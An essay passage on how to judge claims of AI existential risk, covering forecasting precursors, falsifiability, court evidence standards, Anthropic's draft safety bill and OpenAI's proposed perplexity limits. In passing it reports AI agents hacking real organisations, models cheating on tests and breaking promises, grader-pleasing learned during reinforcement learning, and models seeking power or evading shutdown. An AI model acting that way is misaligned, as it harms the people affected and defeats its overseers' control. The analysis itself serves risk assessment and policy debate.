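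AI is most like nuclear war. Smaller events have happened, such as models cheating on tests or hacking real organisations, but nobody has found a rule that relates their frequency to the probability of a catastrophe. Astronomers can extrapolate from small asteroids to large ones because both obey the same laws, but believers and sceptics disagree about whether weak and strong AI systems fail in the same ways (claim 5).

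### The chance that the argument is wrong

Nobody should be as sure as 1 in 10^40 of anything that depends on a long argument. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a safety report tells us only how likely a disaster is if the report's argument is sound. The full probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A),

where X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound. Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. We think there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument has a serious flaw, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it does. The total is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of the risk comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

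Serious flaws in scientific calculations are not rare. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 predicted 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction that supplied most of the energy. An influential analysis put the risk from strange matter below 2 in a billion for each year a collider ran, but its argument needed about 30 steps. Even a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mistake at each step would give a 0.3 per cent chance of at least one mistake.

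Ord and colleagues also report a flaw that Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark found in the argument from cosmic rays in 2005. A collider had been running for five years by then. Bostrom and Tegmark said the earth's survival could not count as evidence of safety, because nobody would be here to notice if it had been destroyed. Some very capable people made a mistake, either in the original argument or, if Thomas is right about the anthropic shadow, in the correction.

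Scientists can reduce this danger by using several independent arguments. A later study of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider argued that they would evaporate almost at once. It also showed that even if they didn't, any black holes able to consume the earth quickly would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

Ord and colleagues say that their correction matters little for moderate probabilities, where it might change 10 per cent to 10.001. That is true when the argument is almost certainly sound, but nobody can say that about arguments over AI. Suppose a sceptic's argument puts the risk at 0.01 per cent. If the sceptic admits a 10 per cent chance that the argument is flawed, and a 5 per cent risk in that case, the total rises to about 0.5 per cent. Now suppose a believer's argument puts the risk at 99 per cent. With the same chance of a flaw, and a 20 per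 cent risk in that case, the total falls to about 91 per cent. People at both extremes should therefore move towards the middle, but the sceptic's estimate changes much more in proportion, rising about fiftyfold.

### Precursors

Ord and colleagues add that an estimate of a rare disaster is easier to check if the same theory also predicts smaller, more common ones. For AI, people can look for precursors, which are observable events that should become more likely before a catastrophe if the theory predicting it is right.

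Suppose a forecaster gives a 40 per cent chance that a particular sign will appear by 2030. She puts the risk of catastrophe at 22 per cent if it appears and 2 per cent if it doesn't. Her total is

0.4 × 0.22 + 0.6 × 0.02 = 0.088 + 0.012 = 10 per cent.

A forecaster might put the risk at 10 per cent and say that she will lower it to 2 per cent if a particular sign has not appeared by the end of 2030. If the sign does not appear, she is committed to 2 per cent unless she can point to other new evidence. If she had said only "10 per cent", she could repeat that figure in 2031 whatever happened.

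The sign also allows a contrastive test. If a sceptic had given it a 5 per cent chance, its appearance would favour her forecast over the sceptic's by 8 to 1, and its absence would favour the sceptic's by 95 to 60, or about 1.6 to 1. But this tests only their forecasts of the sign. Nobody has tested whether 22 per cent and 2 per cent are the right risks to attach to it. People who believe the extreme form of claim 5 can't name any precursor.

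The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to find good precursors. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters and turned their suggestions into 75 precisely defined questions. The ultimate question was whether AI would reduce the human population below 5,000 before 2100. Eight sceptical superforecasters and 11 worried experts then estimated how likely some of the precursors were and how much each would change their minds. On average, the superforecasters put the ultimate risk at 0.25 per cent and the experts put it at about 17 per cent.

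| Sign | Superforecasters: chance of the sign | Superforecasters: effect on risk | Experts: chance of the sign | Experts: effect on risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems keep many people from their money, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs by 2030 | 16% | × 13 | 37% | × 1.9 |
| Experts think extinction-level pathogens will soon be feasible and fairly cheap, by 2030 | 39% | × 1.9 | 25% | × 0.8 |
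| Developers shut down an expensive AI system because it sought power, by 2050 | 38% | × 2.4 | 54% | × 1.4 |
| No AI system is both generally capable and apparently aligned by 2070 | 34% | × 0.8 | 46% | × 1.5 |

The last sign would worry the experts but slightly reassure the superforecasters, perhaps because the superforecasters took it to mean that nobody had built such capable AI. People who agree on what they saw could therefore revise their risk estimates in opposite directions, so they need to say in advance whether a sign would raise or lower their estimates.

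We shouldn't rely much on the exact figures. Only four to six experts answered each question, and the 13 in the first row comes mainly from one superforecaster who would raise their estimate a hundredfold. The differences in how informative the signs were could easily be due to chance.

The third sign requires that developers have to disable a system that cost over $5 million after it does something like gaining significant resources, spreading itself or hacking. The OpenAI agents that hacked other companies in July 2026 come close, but whether they count depends on what the system cost and whether OpenAI had to disable it because of the hacking. If they do count, the superforecasters' own answers imply that they should more than double their estimate on average, though this would still raise 0.25 per cent to only about 0.6 per cent.

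McCaslin and colleagues also measured how much of a person's uncertainty about extinction each sign would be expected to remove. For the experts, the best sign was the absence of an aligned system by 2070, which would remove about 15 per cent. For the superforecasters, the best sign was AI unintentionally killing more than a million people by 2050, followed by a response that experts judged ineffective. That sign would remove about 6 per cent. By the standard formula from information theory, the invented sign above would remove about 17 per cent, so real precursors are weaker than the example suggests.

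Several signs together can be more informative than one. When seven of the superforecasters considered every combination of four signs, their average estimate of the risk was 0.94 per cent, partly because two of them had raised their estimates since the earlier survey. The estimate rose about elevenfold if all four signs appeared and fell to about 0.3 per cent if none did. These forecasts commit sceptics too, because a superforecaster who saw all four signs and still said 0.94 per cent would be contradicting them.

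The Forecasting Research Institute's other study, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and bring the two sides closer together. In 2023, 11 sceptics and 11 worried participants spent eight weeks on the search. One of the best questions was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown without help. Theoretical arguments hadn't persuaded the sceptics, but many said that a real demonstration would move them. The worried group would be somewhat reassured if years of progress passed without one. However, the participants' answers implied that one of the best questions would close only about 5 per cent of the gap between the groups, or roughly one percentage point out of 20.

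Much of the gap concerns later events. The worried group's median forecast for when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The two groups gave similar chances, 40 and 30 per cent, that AI would severely harm humanity within the next thousand years, including by causing extinction or large falls in population or well-being. Many of these sceptics therefore have stronger doubts about a disaster this century than about one ever happening, and signs due by 2030 can do little to test a forecast for 2450.

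*Improving judgments of existential risk* recommends scoring such distant forecasts now by having good forecasters try to predict one another's answers, a method called reciprocal scoring. Narayanan and Kapoor say it has worked about as well as ordinary scoring in some other settings, including forecasts of the effects of Covid-19 policies. But forecasters who share the same mistake can predict one another perfectly, and the medians from the 2022 tournament are now obvious answers to copy.

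Conditional forecasts can at least be partly checked against events. In August 2024, Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) opened to the public the extinction question, four of the most informative signs, and the forecasts linking them. Forecasters will learn whether they were right about the signs in time to revise their estimates of the risk.

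## What a failed test means for belief, courts and regulation

A claim can fail Overton's criteria and still be true, and people sometimes have good reason to act on a claim they think is probably false. A father who finds his toddler beside an open bottle of pills should call a doctor, even though he has no scientific theory about what happened and the child may well have swallowed nothing. Astronomers have excellent evidence that the sun will make the earth uninhabitable in about a billion years, but nobody needs to act on it now. Whether a claim of existential risk from AI is scientific, whether it is credible and whether anyone should act on it are therefore separate questions.

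### Unfalsifiable and false

The fact that a claim is unfalsifiable is not evidence that it is false. Nobody will ever find out whether the number of birds alive at a given moment in 1500 was odd or even, so both answers are unfalsifiable, yet one of them is true. If unfalsifiability were evidence that a claim is false, it would count equally against both answers.

Some untestable claims have very good support. The universe is expanding, and some galaxies are so far away that the light they emit today will never reach us. We can't check that they still exist, but astronomers believe they do because it follows from laws tested elsewhere. The testable parts of the case for AI catastrophe could support the untestable parts in the same way. That support is weaker, though, because nobody has well-tested laws connecting today's models to a superintelligence.

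Other claims are just hard to test now. In 1835 the philosopher Auguste Comte said that people could never learn what the stars are made of. About 25 years later, physicists were working it out from the colours in starlight. Better tools for looking inside AI models might similarly make claims about hidden misalignment testable.

We should still be suspicious when somebody is very confident of a claim that nobody can test. Suppose there are 100 claims, of which 50 are true. If tests eliminate 40 of the false ones and none of the true ones, 50 of the 60 survivors are true, or 83 per cent. If nobody can test the claims, all 100 survive and only half of them are true. Each claim is as likely as it was before, but we have lost the usual way of becoming more confident in it. Someone who is 95 per cent sure of an untestable claim needs to explain what, other than a test, raised their confidence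 above 50 per cent.

It also matters how the claim became untestable, because one that was hard to test from the beginning is less suspicious than one that became hard to test after it failed. Hansson, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, compares a creationist who believes that humans lived alongside *Tyrannosaurus rex* with a palaeontologist who has mistaken a dinosaur's thigh bone for a mammal's. Both are wrong, but the palaeontologist will discuss colleagues' objections and probably give in if they are good enough, whereas the creationist has a stock of ways to avoid such objections.

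### What courts have to decide

Overton had to decide what Arkansas could require its schools to teach as science, under a constitution that forbids the state to establish a religion. A school that leaves out a true but unproven idea does little harm, since it can add the idea once there is evidence for it. Overton did not have to consider how a government should respond to a possible danger, where waiting for evidence may do serious harm.

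US courts now use a different list for scientific witnesses. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), two families argued that Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, had caused their children's birth defects. More than 30 published studies had found no such effect in humans, but the families' experts relied on animal experiments and on their own reanalysis of the published data. The Supreme Court told judges to check that an expert's method is reliable before a jury hears the testimony. It suggested that they ask:

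- whether anyone can test the theory or technique, and has done so
- whether it has gone through peer review and publication
- how often it gives wrong answers, and whether there are standards for using it
- whether the relevant scientists generally accept it.

The Court described the inquiry as flexible, so judges can admit expert testimony even if its method does badly on one point. The Court sent the case back, and an appeals court excluded the families' experts in 1995.

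Like Overton's list, the Daubert factors include testability, and the Court quoted Popper on falsifiability. Chief Justice Rehnquist, who dissented in part, complained that he didn't know what falsifiability meant here and suspected that some judges wouldn't either. The factors leave out Overton's natural law and tentativeness criteria. Of the factors Daubert adds, the error rate is the most useful for disputes about AI, because it applies to a method and doesn't require anyone to decide what science is.

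Suppose one witness testifies that a model broke its promises in 87 per cent of about 300 trials, and another that AI has a 10 per cent chance of causing human extinction by 2100. The first witness can describe the experiment and its margin of error, and other researchers can repeat it if they have access to the model. The second can't give an error rate, because nobody can score forecasts of extinction. A judge would probably admit the first witness's testimony and might well exclude the second's.

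Excluding the forecast would not show that it is wrong. Justice Blackmun, who wrote the Court's opinion, accepted that judges would sometimes keep genuine insights from a jury. He thought this was justified because the law "must resolve disputes finally and quickly". That reasoning is sensible when a court is deciding who should pay for an injury that has already happened. But a regulator deciding whether to allow something dangerous may have to use evidence that a court would exclude.

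### Acting on weak evidence

Hansson writes that it may be legitimate to take precautions when there is "valid but yet insufficient evidence" of an environmental hazard. He distinguishes this from acting against an alleged hazard for which there is no valid evidence. This distinction is more useful to regulators than either list.

The reason for acting on insufficient evidence is that the two possible mistakes may have very different costs. Let B be the cost of a precaution that turns out to be unnecessary, and R the extra harm from doing without it if the danger is real. If p is the probability that the danger is real, the precaution is worth taking when

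p × R > (1 − p) × B, or p > B / (B + R).

If wrongly acting and wrongly doing nothing are equally bad, the threshold for acting is a probability of 50 per cent, which is the ordinary standard in civil trials. If wrongly doing nothing is 99 times as bad as wrongly acting, the threshold falls to 1 per cent.

For extinction, R is so large that the threshold is almost zero, and the formula seems to justify any precaution against any imagined catastrophe of this kind. But one can also imagine the precaution causing the extinction, for example because slowing AI leaves humanity without a cure for some future plague. Without valid evidence for either story, the formula gives no reason to prefer one over the other. Hansson's distinction avoids this problem by requiring some evidence before anyone applies the formula.

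Claims of AI risk have some evidence of this kind. Controlled experiments have found that training can produce behaviour nobody intended, and AI agents have hacked real organisations. This doesn't establish that a catastrophe is coming, but it is valid evidence for some of the steps in the argument. Nobody has comparable evidence that any system is hiding its misalignment perfectly.

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many "bold yet often unsubstantiated claims". Some of the papers tied the loss of human control to machines becoming conscious. The reviewers think such futures cannot be proved or disproved, only judged more or less plausible. They want regulators to attend to how companies and governments are using AI now.

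Their criticism of the papers may well be fair, but it is not a good guide to today's evidence. They searched for papers in September 2024, before most of the experiments on training. They included only work listed in two academic databases, while much AI safety research first appears elsewhere. Although nobody can prove or disprove a whole story about the future, researchers can test some of the claims it depends on.

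### How much evidence to wait for

The International AI Safety Report, an assessment by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls the regulator's problem an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early, on limited evidence, may adopt useless or unnecessary measures, while those that wait for strong evidence may be unprepared, especially if AI's abilities improve suddenly.

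In 2024 this became a dispute about SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have required safety testing of the most capable models. The governor vetoed it. Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, reported a sudden increase in calls for "evidence-based policy" from academics, executives and politicians. Many of them were sceptical of catastrophic risk and implied that lawmakers should leave it alone until someone had evidence of it. Bareis and colleagues point out that the bill referred to models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist", which made it easy to attack.

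Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that too high a standard of evidence leads governments to neglect certain risks systematically. They compare the calls for evidence to the rhetoric that opponents of regulation used about tobacco around 1965 and fossil fuels around 1985. They also argue that the AI community's evidence has systematic biases. This argument deserves to be taken seriously partly because AI companies hold much of the best evidence about their own models and can keep it private, as Anthropic did with much of METR's evidence.

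The two historical cases are less persuasive than they look, because in both the danger turned out to be real. In 1974 biologists paused some experiments that combined genes from different species, for fear of creating new diseases. The US government adopted strict rules two years later, then relaxed them as the danger came to seem smaller. Someone could instead choose this case to argue that early fears are exaggerated. It could equally show that acting on weak evidence does little lasting harm if the rules are easy to reverse.

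Casper and colleagues' main proposal, in the online version of *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, is that the first aim of regulation should be to help people identify, study and discuss the risks. This proposal doesn't depend on the examples, and many advocates of evidence could accept it. *Advancing Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, by Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2025), also argues that evidence should guide policy and warns that this is "far from inevitable". Its 20 authors include Arvind Narayanan, who with Sayash Kapoor had criticised the use of extinction probabilities in policy.

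Narayanan and Kapoor recommend that governments adopt policies that are compatible with a wide range of estimates of the risk and would be worth having even if it were negligible. Requiring companies to report incidents is probably one such policy, since the reports would also help with fraud and hacking. Narayanan and Kapoor reject restrictions on AI development, which they think might increase the risk and would be justified only if it were both serious and urgent.

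This is attractive because people who disagree about catastrophe can support the same law. But a policy that is acceptable on every view may be far from the best on the view that turns out to be right. Suppose these invented numbers measure the total harm under three policies:

| Policy | Harm if the danger is small | Harm if the danger is large |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 100 |
| Require reports and testing | 1 | 80 |
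| Limit AI's abilities | 10 | 40 |

Doing nothing has the lowest expected harm if the chance of a large danger is below about 5 per cent, reports and testing if it is between about 5 and 18 per cent, and limits if it is above about 18 per cent. So Narayanan and Kapoor still rely partly on a probability, because anyone who stops at reports and testing is implicitly assuming that the danger isn't very likely.

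The table leaves out the main advantage of reports and testing, which is that they might reveal a large danger in time for a government to impose limits. How much this advantage matters depends on claim 5. Gathering evidence first is an excellent plan if dangerous systems usually show warning signs, but if they don't, the reports will look reassuring until it is too late to act.

### The standard of proof in Anthropic's draft bill

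In October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) adds that the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Independent evaluators who found such a risk would have 72 hours to report it to the Commerce Department. AI companies could pay these evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the results.

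The Commerce Department couldn't block a model itself. Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that it would have to petition a federal court, which would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. The court would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm its developer, its users and the public (B in the formula above). Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available (R).

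Fifty deaths is far below extinction, so a case about catastrophe would have little trouble meeting the threshold for harm. The word "imminent" would be a much bigger obstacle. Evidence that somebody is about to use a model for a cyberattack could meet that requirement, but evidence that a model may have hidden goals, which it would act on only after its successors become more capable, probably couldn't. Anthropic's June policy framework (2026) had used a looser term, defining catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk".

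The word "risk" also leaves open how probable the harm has to be, which is a separate question from how strong the evidence must be. A court could be quite sure that a model has a 5 per cent chance of causing a disaster and still have to decide whether 5 per cent is enough. If the law doesn't set a threshold, that decision is left to the judge.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the basic approach in a statement that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs protection against abuse, so courts should apply a meaningful standard. He compared this to how courts handle urgent workplace dangers, and agreed that the bar "can't be so high that the power never gets used". He also said it was probably time to reconsider the thresholds,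 which came from Californian law.

Mowshowitz replied that workplace dangers are ordinary, whereas a mistake with frontier AI could be permanent. He thinks the government should be able to take a model down before arguing about it. He also pointed out that even under workplace safety law, officials can get a temporary court order without notifying the employer beforehand. His argument is strong for a model that might cause a permanent catastrophe. Cimino's worry about abuse is also reasonable, since a government that can shut down a company's main product on suspicion can use that threat for other purposes. A short, automatic suspension followed by a quick hearing would largely address both concerns.

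Hashim considers Anthropic's draft worse than the FRONTIER Act, a bill by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, partly because the draft sets no standards for evaluators. He does think the draft's provisions on company security and on models that escape containment are good. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company will revise the draft.

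With the evidence now available, a company that had to prove its models had no hidden misalignment would probably fail, and so would a government that had to prove they did. Even METR's reviewers, who thought the risk from Anthropic's models was low, didn't think the company had ruled out misalignment. Whether companies can release new models therefore depends largely on who has the burden of proof, at least until the tests improve.

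### Limits tied to a measurement

OpenAI has proposed a rule that wouldn't require anyone to prove that a catastrophe is imminent. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Eight days earlier, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company's chief scientist argued that developers should compare their models' capability by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen (Pachocki, 2026).

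If a model gives the words that actually come next the probabilities p₁, p₂, … pₙ, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n).

Suppose a model gives three successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, so the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words. A lower perplexity is better. Researchers often use the natural logarithm of the perplexity, which they call the loss.

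Pachocki proposes shared limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would promise not to cross until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reaches "a certain concrete milestone". This reverses the burden of proof in Anthropic's draft. A developer that reached a limit would have to stop until the milestone was met, even if nobody could show that its next model was dangerous.

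Kaplan welcomed the publication of OpenAI's figures and released Anthropic's own, but argued that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Developers measure it before reinforcement learning begins, so it doesn't reflect anything a model learns afterwards, and a limit on it would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. The difference was largely due to reinforcement learning.

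The push towards reinforcement learning is the most worrying of these problems. In the experiments on o3, the model's tendency to please its grader grew during reinforcement learning. A limit on perplexity alone could therefore lead companies to rely more on the stage of training that has produced some of the clearest evidence of unintended goals. Lorica also notes Anthropic's concern that companies could use the wait to find better training methods. If they applied them all at once when the limit was lifted, the next model might be such a large jump that lessons from the previous one would be harder to apply.

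Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much a limit might slow progress. Among models that anyone can download, those with the same perplexity improved about 52 per cent as fast as the best ones (range 35 to 75 per cent). If the same were true of the leading companies' models, an improvement that now takes a year would take about 23 months under a limit. Ivanov isn't sure the estimate would hold for those companies, especially if they had no other way to improve their models.

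In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think limiting perplexity is a good idea but weaker than other ways of slowing AI down. Pachocki himself had admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and that nobody knows how low it can go. Larsen and colleagues add that developers could cheat, for instance by building a very capable model that never uses the letter "Z" and so predicts ordinary text badly. But they think a number is harder to game than a company's written argument that its model is safe, and that perplexity could be one part of a better system.

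The milestone needs to be as precise as the limit. If developers only have to understand their models "well enough", a company under commercial pressure can always decide that its understanding is sufficient, and no observation will prove it wrong. A testable milestone might require outside auditors to find at least nine out of ten hidden goals that other researchers had planted in a model, with few false alarms. Companies would have to agree on the figure before anyone reached the limit.
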